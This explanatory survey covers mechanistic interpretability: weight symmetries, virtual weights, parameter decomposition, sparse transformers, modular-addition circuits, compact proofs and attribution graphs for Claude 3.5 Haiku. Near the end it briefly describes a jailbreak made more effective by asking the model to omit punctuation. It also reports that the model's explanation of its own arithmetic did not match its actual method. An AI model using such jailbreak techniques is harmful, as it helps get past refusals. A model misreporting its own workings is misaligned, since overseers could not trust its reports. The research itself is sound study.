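where w stands for the incoming weights, b for the bias and v for the outgoing weights. With α = 2 and the inputs 2, −1 and 3, a neuron changes like this:

| Version | Incoming weights | Bias | Weighted sum | After ReLU | Outgoing weight | Contribution |
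|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5, 1, 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Rescaled | 1, 2, 0.4 | −0.2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves its contribution to the next layer the same on every input, because ReLU(2z) = 2 × ReLU(z). For example, an incoming weight of 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 4 can become 1 and 2. An incoming weight of 0.5 is therefore neither large nor small in itself. Rescaling does preserve the signs of the weights, the ratios between a neuron's incoming weights, and the product of each incoming weight with each outgoing one.

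As *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) explains, reordering depends on how the neurons connect, while rescaling depends mainly on the nonlinearity. With Swish instead of ReLU, rescaling would change the neuron's contribution from 1.24 to 1.46. A SwiGLU neuron still allows some rescaling because it multiplies the Swish by a plain weighted sum. Doubling its up vector and halving its output vector leaves its contribution unchanged, but doubling its gate vector instead would change it.

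### Rotating the residual stream

The residual stream can be changed in far more ways without affecting what the network computes. Components read the stream through weighted sums and write to it by adding vectors, so if we rotate every vector in the stream and rotate all the readers and writers to match, each weighted sum stays the same. For example, if the stream is (3, 4) and a neuron's gate vector is (1, 0), the gate sum is 3. A 45-degree rotation turns the stream into (−0.71, 4.95) and the gate vector into (0.71, 0.71), and the sum is still 3. The neuron's weights have changed from 1 and 0 to two equal values, but the neuron does the same thing as before.

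*ARO* (2026) points out that the token embeddings, all the layers and the unembedding must share the same rotation. RMSNorm, the usual normalisation step, allows this rotation once engineers move its learned scale factors into the weights that follow, because it then only divides the stream by a measure of its length, which a rotation doesn't change. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the stream's entries, which depends on the axes. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to rewrite a model that uses LayerNorm so that the rotation works there too.

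A rotation in the 4,096 dimensions of Qwen3-8B's residual stream has about 8.4 million independent angles. It can turn a neuron's gate vector into any other vector of the same length, so none of its 4,096 weights has a fixed value. Rotation preserves the lengths of the vectors and the angles between them, and therefore their dot products.

We can't rotate the neurons in this way. Suppose two ReLU neurons have weighted sums of 1 and −1, so their activations are 1 and 0. If we rotate the sums by 45 degrees, they become 1.41 and 0. ReLU leaves these unchanged, so rotating back gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. Because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, only special changes, such as reordering the neurons, can be undone after it is applied. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) therefore rotates the residual stream but only reorders the MLP's hidden layer. This is why it makes sense to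 ask what a neuron means but not, in general, what the 500th entry of the residual stream means. A weight between the two connects a neuron to an arbitrary axis.

Trained models sometimes have unusually large values along a few axes of the residual stream. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates models to spread out these outliers, so that four bits are enough to store each number. The rotation itself leaves the model's output unchanged, so the function the model computes doesn't depend on those axes, even if training favoured them.

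Zhao's (2025) survey, *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, attributes a significant part of the redundancy in networks' parameters to symmetries. Some of the redundancy also arises because networks can learn different algorithms for the same task.

### Virtual weights

To find out how one neuron affects a later one, we need a quantity that doesn't change when the stream is rotated. One such quantity is the dot product of the first neuron's output vector and the second neuron's gate vector, which researchers call a virtual weight. If the output vector is (1, 2) and the gate vector is (3, −1), the virtual weight is 3 − 2 = 1. Apart from normalisation, each unit of the first neuron's activation then adds 1 to the second neuron's gate sum. We couldn't learn this from any one of the four individual weights, and rotating the stream would change all four while leaving the virtual weight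 at 1.

Virtual weights far outnumber the parameters that produce them. Qwen3-8B has about 95 billion pairs of neurons in different layers, and each pair has two virtual weights, one for the later neuron's gate vector and one for its up vector. The neurons' 5.4 billion weights determine all 190 billion virtual weights, so training can't set each one independently, and some will be by-products of others.

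The toy model of superposition already contained such by-products in its interference terms, the dot products wᵢ · wⱼ. These are virtual weights that connect one feature's input to another's output. In a July 2025 note on this model, Anthropic's researchers suggested that whether anyone can analyse a whole network, rather than its behaviour on one input at a time, may depend on whether they can ignore interference weights.

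### Interference weights in a trained transformer

Turner and colleagues define an interference weight as a virtual weight between interpretable components that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They looked for such weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, trained on English text and code. The components were tokens, positions in the text, output logits and 4,096 features from a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. They left out normalisation, so multiplying the matrices gave the exact connections, except for the transcoder's error, which they added back separately. This produced 331 million virtual weights, over 100 times the number of parameters.

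In one language model, the largest virtual weight from the token "IN" on the direct path to the logits favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. When the model has read most of the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" and the latest token is "IN", the correct next token is "E", but this weight still raises the logit for "utions". Polysemantic neurons can't be the cause, because tokens and logits have obvious meanings. The connection is a side effect of representing 4,096 tokens in a residual stream with only 256 dimensions.

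Turner and colleagues gave virtual weights two scores. *Effectiveness* estimates how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. For a weight w that leads directly to a token's logit, it is

effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

where s is the activation of the source and p is the probability the model gives to the token. If other paths keep p close to zero, even a large w has little effect. *Helpfulness* is the average rise in the loss when one removes the weight, so a harmful weight has a negative score.

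Suppose a weight adds 2 to a token's logit, and the token ends up with a probability of 1%. If some other token comes next, removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.0087. If the favoured token comes next, removing the weight raises the loss by 1.99. The weight therefore lowers the average loss as long as its token comes next more than about 0.4% of the time. This means a weight can be useful even if the token it favours rarely comes next, but "utions" never comes next when its weight favours it.

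The size of a virtual weight was a poor guide to its helpfulness, with exceptions such as a feature for Chinese text whose largest weights were quite helpful. Effectiveness was a better guide. The "utions" weight was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", and sorting by effectiveness put "E" second, behind "T". In each family of connections, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one, but among moderately effective weights, helpful and harmful ones were mixed.

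Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, from about 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But the remaining 15% of the 331 million virtual weights is still 50 million, far more than the model's 2.9 million parameters. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, nearly half were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that about 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total benefit, which would still leave eight million to interpret. They suspect that the solution is to choose better components rather than to improve the score.

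Even a large virtual weight between readable components can mislead. One feature in the model responds to line breaks in code, but ranking its weights by size would give the wrong explanation of it. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but a second path, through the attention layer, carries almost the opposite signal from the same positions, and the two nearly cancel. The weights that matter are negative ones from other whitespace tokens, which prevent the feature from responding to those tokens.

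The study covers a tiny one-layer model. Measuring helpfulness took a billion tokens for each sampled weight, and neither score extends easily to large models. Some of the transcoder's features were polysemantic, so part of the remaining complexity may come from the transcoder. Both scores are averages over ordinary text, so a weight that matters only very rarely could look like interference.

### Splitting the parameters into parts

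If neither single weights nor virtual weights are satisfactory units, one could let an algorithm look for better ones. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all of a network's parameters as one long vector θ and split it into a sum:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + …

Each component P has the same length as the parameter vector θ, so it can include weights from any neuron or layer. One component might encode the knowledge that the sky is blue. Removing it should leave the output unchanged when the input text is unrelated to that fact.

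There are endless ways to write a vector as a sum, so the method needs to say which ones are good. Braun and colleagues look for components that add up to the original parameters, that are as few as possible on any one input, and that are individually simple. Their algorithm, attribution-based parameter decomposition, trains the components as follows:

1. It penalises any difference between the sum of the components and θ.
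2. For each input, it uses derivatives to estimate how much each component contributes to the output.
3. It keeps only the components with the highest estimates, runs the network with their sum as its parameters, and penalises any difference from the original output.
4. It penalises complicated components. The simplest kind of weight matrix, one of rank one, reads a single direction V and writes a single direction U, so it turns an activation x into (V · x) × U. Higher ranks need more such pairs.

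On a toy model that stores 40 features in ten dimensions, the components pointed in almost the same direction as the weights for the individual features (cosine similarity 0.996) but were about 6% too short. In a network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, a description in terms of neurons could not give each function its own neuron. The algorithm found a component for each function, although some components also computed part of another function.

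The method was impractical for larger models because a thousand components for Qwen3-8B would require eight trillion numbers. Researchers also had to guess in advance how many components an input needs, and derivatives can be a poor estimate of the effect of removing a component.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, solved these problems by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, or subcomponents. For a matrix of 768 by 3,072, a subcomponent needs 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million. A small extra network predicts each subcomponent's causal importance g on a given input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (essential). The algorithm then multiplies the subcomponent by

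m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 stays as it is, while one with g = 0 can shrink by any amount. Training penalises changes in the output, which pushes g up where a subcomponent matters, and penalises g itself, which pushes it down everywhere else. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* compares this to Jenga, a game in which players remove blocks from a tower without toppling it.

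Scaling subcomponents by random amounts catches errors that removing them all at once would miss. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both has no effect, so both look unimportant. But if the random multipliers are 0.9 and 0.2, the logit changes by 4.5 − 1 = 3.5, which shows that neither is safe to remove. The new method recovered the known mechanisms in all the earlier toy models and in two harder ones.

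### What the method found in a language model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, made two main changes so that the method would work on a language model. First, the new version, VPD, uses adversarial multipliers as well as random ones. It uses gradient ascent to search for the permitted multipliers that damage the output most, and training then reduces that damage. Second, the researchers had noticed that some subcomponents did two unrelated jobs, one when their input was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative, much like the two poles of a neuron. VPD therefore has a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of tokens on which a subcomponent matters. If such a subcomponent matters on 1,000 tokens, the penalty is about 9,970, but splitting it into two that each matter on 500 tokens reduces the total to about 8,970.

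This penalty could encourage endless splitting, as in SAEs, but the random and adversarial multipliers prevent that. Suppose the algorithm replaced one general mechanism with ten copies for ten kinds of text. Each copy would have to produce the full effect when the other nine were off, so with all ten on, the effect would be ten times too strong. Because the multipliers can switch unimportant subcomponents on as well as off, training would penalize the split. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in line with dictionary size.

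Their model had four layers and 67 million parameters. They split 24 matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 had any effect, and an average of 205 mattered at each token. Linsefors, a co-author, used such counts to argue against superposition in MLP neurons. Many subcomponents had recognisable roles, and an AI judge found the texts that activated them about as coherent as those that activated ordinary transcoder features. In one attention layer, a pair of subcomponents directed attention to recent tokens across several heads. Studying one head at a time, as researchers usually do, would have split this mechanism into pieces.

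However, the subcomponents don't fully reproduce the original model, which had a loss of 2.71. With all the subcomponents switched on, the loss was 2.72, but with only the important ones it was 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The results were worse in the adversarial test, where Bushnaq and colleagues measured the change in the model's predictions by the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging multipliers, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 40 after 320 steps. So removing certain combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents severely damages the model's output.

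It is unclear how much this matters. If each of 10,000 unused subcomponents has a tiny effect of 0.001, an adversary that makes them all act in the same direction can produce an effect of 10, though this would not happen in ordinary use. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore think that complete robustness is too strict a requirement, but they don't know how much is enough. Explanations can change a great deal with the standard of robustness. The model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547 after "< u , v", and 14 subcomponents were enough to reproduce this prediction if all the others stayed off, but they failed completely against adversarial multipliers. For the similar prompt "< u", the circuit that survived the adversarial test had 162 subcomponents.

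As a test, the researchers edited one subcomponent by hand to make the model turn every emoticon into a surprised face. The edited subcomponent read the same direction as before but wrote the direction for the letter "o". The edit worked, with some side effects on other text. A standard fine-tuning method trained on 947 examples struck a better balance between making the change and limiting side effects, even though the researchers had picked a task that suited their method. Still, they could make the edit without any training examples because they knew what the subcomponent did.

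The method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* hasn't yet fully explained even this small model, although the researchers call it "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about in their announcement of the paper. Their circuit diagrams show how strongly one subcomponent influences another, but nobody could calculate the model's output from a diagram alone. An online commenter on the paper says the method would also struggle to separate circuits that are all used on every token, because it relies on finding inputs where one circuit matters and another doesn't.

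### Training networks with few weights

Another approach is to train a network whose individual weights are easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

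Requiring most weights to be zero gives the residual stream meaningful axes. A rotated copy of a sparse network would compute the same function, but the rotation would mix the axes and replace most of the zeros with small numbers, as it did for the gate vector (1, 0). Training can therefore keep only the equivalent versions that have very few connections. It also has to find a function that such a network can compute, so a sparse model may work differently from an ordinary one.

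The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each one. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary (dense) model with the same loss on its training data. One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit has only nine connections, but its four main parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so they probably also take part in other computations.

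Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens. If each open bracket counts as 1, two of them among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 tokens give only 0.05. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would treat a long nested list as a flat one. They tested this on lists that had not been used to find the circuit, and the model did start to close them with too few brackets. Long nested lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability.

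Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models. At a fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Using a larger model improves both, but the researchers had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Circuits for harder tasks also still contained neurons with several functions. Turner and colleagues cite a replication by Drori, who found that small circuits can fail to reflect what the model computes.

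To apply the idea to existing models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of a dense model. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. This is an early result on very small models, but it suggests that a sparse model could help researchers understand a dense one.

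### Testing weights one at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested how many single weights have a short description. They set one weight to zero, recorded which predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short program that picks out the affected tokens. A program passed if it picked out at most half of all tokens, restoring the weight only on those tokens undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it only on the other tokens undid at most 25%. The stricter "robust" standard required a reliably good average score on ten new samples of text.

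| Model | Nonzero weights that passed on one new sample | Nonzero weights that passed the robust standard |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The rotation symmetry would lead us to expect the low rates for dense models, since most of the weights that enter a neuron in these models come from axes with no meaning of their own. Noise may also account for part of the difference, because removing one weight from a dense model usually changes the loss so little that the effect is hard to measure. Rare exceptions, known as super weights, can cripple a large language model when removed.

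In the sparse models, single weights can be more specific than the neurons they feed. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero incoming weights. The descriptions link some of these weights to one-digit numbers, some to two-digit numbers and some to three-digit numbers, differences that the label "detects digits" would leave out.

Even so, 85% of the nonzero weights in that model were left without a robust description. The share that truly lack one is probably lower, because the programs mostly used only a token and its immediate neighbours. A weight that matters only inside an open string, for example, would have failed the test even if its role were simple. The descriptions that passed specify when a weight matters, but not what it contributes to the computation.

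## What is known about the functions trained networks compute

To explain a whole network, researchers have to combine explanations of its parts into one account of how it computes its answers, including its answers to inputs that were not in its training data. They have come close for a few very small networks. The best known adds numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours.

### Addition on a clock

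Addition modulo 113 gives the remainder after dividing the sum of two numbers by 113. For example, 70 + 60 = 130, so the answer is 17. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons on this task, using 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers. The network quickly memorised those pairs but got most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to answer nearly all the others correctly. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

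The network's method treats each number as an angle:

1. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The network represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b by cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention and MLP layers combine them: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).
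4. The logit for c is the sum of these cosines over five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

At k = 14, the number 70 has an angle of 242.1 degrees and 60 has one of 156.1 degrees. In step 2, the first identity gives (−0.468)(−0.914) − (−0.884)(0.405) = 0.786, which is the cosine of 38.2 degrees. The two angles add up to 398.2 degrees, which is the same direction as 38.2 degrees, the angle for 17.

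The cosine in step 3 is exactly 1 when c is the right answer. With a single frequency, some wrong answers come very close to 1, so the network needs several:

| Candidate c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
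| 33 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

At k = 14, the answer 25 is almost as good as 17, but the other frequencies rule it out. No wrong answer has a higher total than the answer 33 does. The real network gives the frequencies somewhat different weights, but the principle is the same.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account in several ways. The network produces 113 logits for each of the 12,769 pairs, or about 1.4 million in total. A sum of the five cosines, with one fitted coefficient each, explains 95% of the variance in these logits. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explains over 85% of the variance in the activation. When the researchers replaced these neurons' activations with the formulas' values, the loss rose by only 3%.

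The ablations are stronger evidence. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%, from an already very small 0.00000024. Removing the ten directions in the MLP's activations that carry the five sines and cosines raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that random guessing would give.

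The explanation also revealed progress during training that the usual scores did not show. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the loss stayed flat on both the training pairs and new pairs. Measurements of how much the network relied on the five frequencies showed that it was building the trigonometric method throughout this period. A penalty on large weights then removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on new pairs jumped.

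This network is unusually easy to study because anyone can test all its inputs. The result doesn't automatically carry over to other networks trained on the same task. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), one-layer networks without attention use every available frequency, one-layer transformers use far fewer, and other training settings can produce a different circuit altogether. However, *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes the trigonometric method in an image generator that receives two numbers as pictures and draws their sum.

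Modular multiplication seemed much harder to explain, because networks trained on it appeared to use all the frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to analyzing the networks with the wrong frequencies. Writing each number as a power of the same base turns multiplication into addition of exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 6 is 3³ and 4 is 3⁴, so 6 × 4 is 3⁷, which equals 3. When the researchers ordered the numbers by their exponents, the network's representation became sparse and its neurons fell into clear groups by frequency, showing that the network multiplies by adding exponents.

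### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether an explanation of a network could replace testing it on every input. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

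The networks all use much the same method. An attention head gives each number about 3.44 times as much weight as a number one smaller, then copies the numbers into the output in proportion to their weights. The largest number's share of the attention is smallest for inputs such as 39, 39, 39 and 40, where 40 gets 3.44/(3.44 + 3), or 53%, and the three 39s share the rest.

To turn this account into a proof, the researchers wrote programs that calculate a lower bound on a network's accuracy from its weights. Where the explanation doesn't specify what part of the network does, the programs use the behavior that would reduce accuracy most. A mistaken explanation can therefore weaken the bound but can't make it false.

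| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Treat attention, copying and the direct path to the output as separate parts | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use what each part does | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof covers many inputs with each check. For example, the network must be right on the input 5, 20, 40, 12 if it is right on every input that ends in 12, has 40 as its largest number and contains at most one other number, either 5 or 20. This reduces the number of cases from 16.8 million to the order of 64³, or 262,000.

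The last two rows differ by a refinement for parts that depend on the same number. If the program looks for the worst case of each part separately, it may set this number to 10 for one part and 50 for another. The refinement avoids most of this error by using the fact that some parts hardly vary. It doubles the guarantee with about the same amount of computation.

The guarantee thus measures the quality of an explanation. In some proofs, the researchers simplified the attention calculation to a single direction, which represents the size of the number. Networks for which this simplification was more accurate got better guarantees from proofs of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the method can grade any explanation of a network's mechanism, however researchers arrived at it.

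A guarantee of 70% means that the short proof can't rule out failure on the other 30% of inputs, though the network may get them right. The guarantee can fall below the real accuracy because the program must allow for small errors combining in the worst way. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix in the attention calculation separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't add up in practice. If so, some true statements about a network have no short proof, and the difficulty should get worse in networks deeper than theirs, which had one layer and no MLP neurons. They suggest that future work might settle for estimates of what typically happens.

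### Networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* applies a standard of that kind to a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The center, which also funded Gross and colleagues' project, asks that an explanation let someone estimate the network's accuracy from its weights, without running it on sample inputs. One of its two tests compares the error of these estimates with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation.

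The other, surprise accounting, is stricter. It counts some bits for each fact about the weights that could easily have been otherwise, such as one bit for checking whether a weight is positive. It adds more bits for any part of the network's accuracy that remains surprising after the explanation. An explanation is complete if the total is no more than the number of bits training needed to select the network. This prevents a long list of checks from counting as understanding.

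The researchers have spent the most time on networks that read a sequence of numbers and give the position of the second largest.

| Length of sequence | Hidden neurons | Parameters | Accuracy | Explained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Yes |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | No |

The researchers' analysis of the smallest network let them write down a version that never makes a mistake. It reads the numbers one at a time and updates two neurons, which both start at zero:

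new h₁ = ReLU(x − h₁ + h₂)

new h₂ = ReLU(−x + h₁ − h₂)

The logits for the first and second positions are h₁ − h₂ and h₂ − h₁. If the numbers are 3 and then 5, the neurons' values are 3 and 0 after the first step and 2 and 0 after the second. The logits are then 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position. In general, the neurons' final values are ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the same pair as in the subtracting network for exclusive or.

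The trained network comes close to this. The researchers divided its possible inputs into six regions. In each region, the difference between the logits is a simple weighted difference of the two numbers. In four regions, the weights ensure the right answer. In the other two, the two weights have to be equal, and training made them equal to within about one part in 2,048. That mismatch implies one error in about 13,000 inputs, which is the rate the researchers measured. Their explanation took about 40 bits, 22 of them for the two near-equalities. They consider it plausible that training needed about as many bits, but they didn't measure this.

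Checking one region at a time becomes impractical for longer sequences, because the number of regions grows exponentially. For the network with 432 parameters, the researchers looked for meaningful neurons instead and found approximate descriptions of five. One neuron holds the largest number before the latest one. Another holds how much the latest number raised the maximum. After the numbers 4 and 9, the first neuron holds 4 and the second holds 5.

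They extended this idea to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate, better than the trained one, though it uses 22 neurons instead of 16. They still couldn't explain the trained network. Most of its other 11 neurons have dense connections, most of its neurons have no known counterpart in the hand-built network, and the errors in the approximate descriptions grow as the neurons get more complicated. So someone can describe several of a network's neurons and know a good method for its task without knowing how the network does it.

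This network's accuracy is easy to estimate by sampling, and running it on 10,000 random sequences gives a typical error of 0.2 percentage points. The Alignment Research Center would still regard it as a major breakthrough to match sampling by reasoning from the 432 weights. Volunteers have since described more of the network's neurons and how it treats different orders of the two largest numbers. But in the August 2026 talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton still described such networks as "remarkably challenging to fully interpret".

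### Estimates from the weights alone

The clearest progress since then has been on untrained networks. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026) presents a way to estimate the average output of a network with random weights. The method starts from a description of how the inputs are distributed and calculates how each layer changes that distribution, without running sampled inputs through the network. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation.

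The new method did even better on rare events. Rare failures may matter more for safety than average behavior, but sampling 10,000 inputs gives almost no information about an output that occurs once in a million inputs. The method sometimes estimated probabilities of 1 in 100N to within 30%, using about as much computation as sampling N inputs.

The method assumes that the activations roughly follow a bell curve and tracks the simplest departures from it. Training can make more complicated departures important, so the method doesn't yet work on trained networks. The accompanying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), conjectures that reasoning from the weights can match any other way of estimating if one also knows how training produced them. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* discusses some progress on trained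 networks with two layers. In 2026 the center and AIcrowd organised a contest to predict average activations from weights, and AIcrowd called methods for trained networks "the ultimate goal".

Researchers can explain larger networks if they accept a less strict standard of explanation. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque et al. (2026) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto goals. Some groups of the network's activations represent planned paths, which it extends forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals at the same time. When a path meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so that the network can switch to another route. This explains how the network plans in terms a programmer would recognise, which is different from calculating how often it solves a puzzle.

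### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Language models also do arithmetic, and researchers have traced parts of how they do it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. They trained a transcoder with 30 million features to stand in for the model's MLP neurons. For each prompt, they drew a graph of which features influenced which others, and kept only the most important. The graphs include error terms for what the features miss, and they take the model's attention patterns as given.

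For 36 + 59, the graph shows two paths that run in parallel:

- On the approximate path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92.
- On the last-digit path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for sums ending in 5.

Together the two paths give 95, and neither has to do the whole sum. Suppose the model took the number ending in 5 that is closest to its estimate. The answer would still be right if the estimate were off by up to 4, but an estimate of 89 would lead to 85.

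When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph for that conversation contained the same features as before, so the model hadn't switched methods. Lindsey and colleagues think the explanation doesn't match the method because the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do sums separately. A model's account of its own method is therefore weak evidence of how it works.

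The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 also activates on text that isn't obviously about addition, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of a volume is 1959 plus its number, and the model predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected from the feature's description, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. The researchers don't know how the model recognises that a reference calls for addition.

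Such experiments are necessary because a graph describes the stand-in features, and the original model may work differently. Some of the experiments are weaker evidence than they seem, because the method holds activations in the earlier layers at chosen values, which guarantees that certain effects there agree with the graph. The researchers rely most on changes in the model's final output.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that its attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and that even those accounts cover a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The published examples come from that quarter. The researchers themselves judged which insights were satisfying, a much looser standard than an estimate of accuracy.

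Kantamneni and Tegmark give a partly different account of addition in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers along a helix, a curve that winds around while also moving forward, and they propose that the models add by manipulating these curves in much the same way as the network for modular addition. A helix could carry both kinds of information that Claude uses, since position around a circle of ten points gives a number's last digit and distance along the helix gives its approximate size. But looking up 6 + 9 in a memorised table is a different operation from adding two angles. The studies used different models and tools, so both accounts could be right, or they could describe similar computations in different terms.

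A newer method supports at least one of the 2025 findings. Lindsey and colleagues found that, in about half of the poems they examined, Claude 3.5 Haiku represented a rhyme word before it began the line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same kind of planning in Claude Opus 4.6 in their "rabbit" example, without using a transcoder.

### Inputs that nobody has tried

People can predict a network's behaviour on familiar inputs without understanding any of its parts. For example, someone could ask Claude all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and record the answers. The record would perfectly predict Claude's answers to those prompts, but it wouldn't show how Claude handles longer numbers or a sum hidden in a journal reference.

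Even on familiar kinds of input, testing can miss rare failures. If a model handles 10,000 randomly chosen requests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such requests is below about 3 in 10,000. At a billion requests a day, that could still mean about 300,000 failures a day. This bound applies only if future requests come from the same source as the test requests, which is least likely when someone is trying to make the model fail.

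Testing cannot cover every prompt a language model could receive. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. To know what the model does on most of them, we need something more general than a list of test results, such as an explanation of its mechanism.

Partial explanations have occasionally led to correct predictions about new inputs. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted from a bracket-counting circuit that long nested lists would confuse the model. Lindsey and colleagues studied a jailbreak that made Claude 3.5 Haiku begin to answer a harmful request and refuse only when it started a new sentence. They inferred that asking the model to leave out punctuation might delay the refusal, and this did make the jailbreak somewhat more effective. But their attribution graphs trace only active features, so they didn't show why Claude hadn't refused earlier,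 which would require explaining why other features were inactive.

Predictions like these each concern one weakness and don't show how many others there are. In that sense, Hilton's estimate that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models is easy to believe. *Returning to ARC*, an August 2026 essay by the Alignment Research Center's executive director, gives an example. We can measure how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated mathematics problems, but we can't calculate that rate from how the model works, so we don't know which changes to the problems would make it fail.

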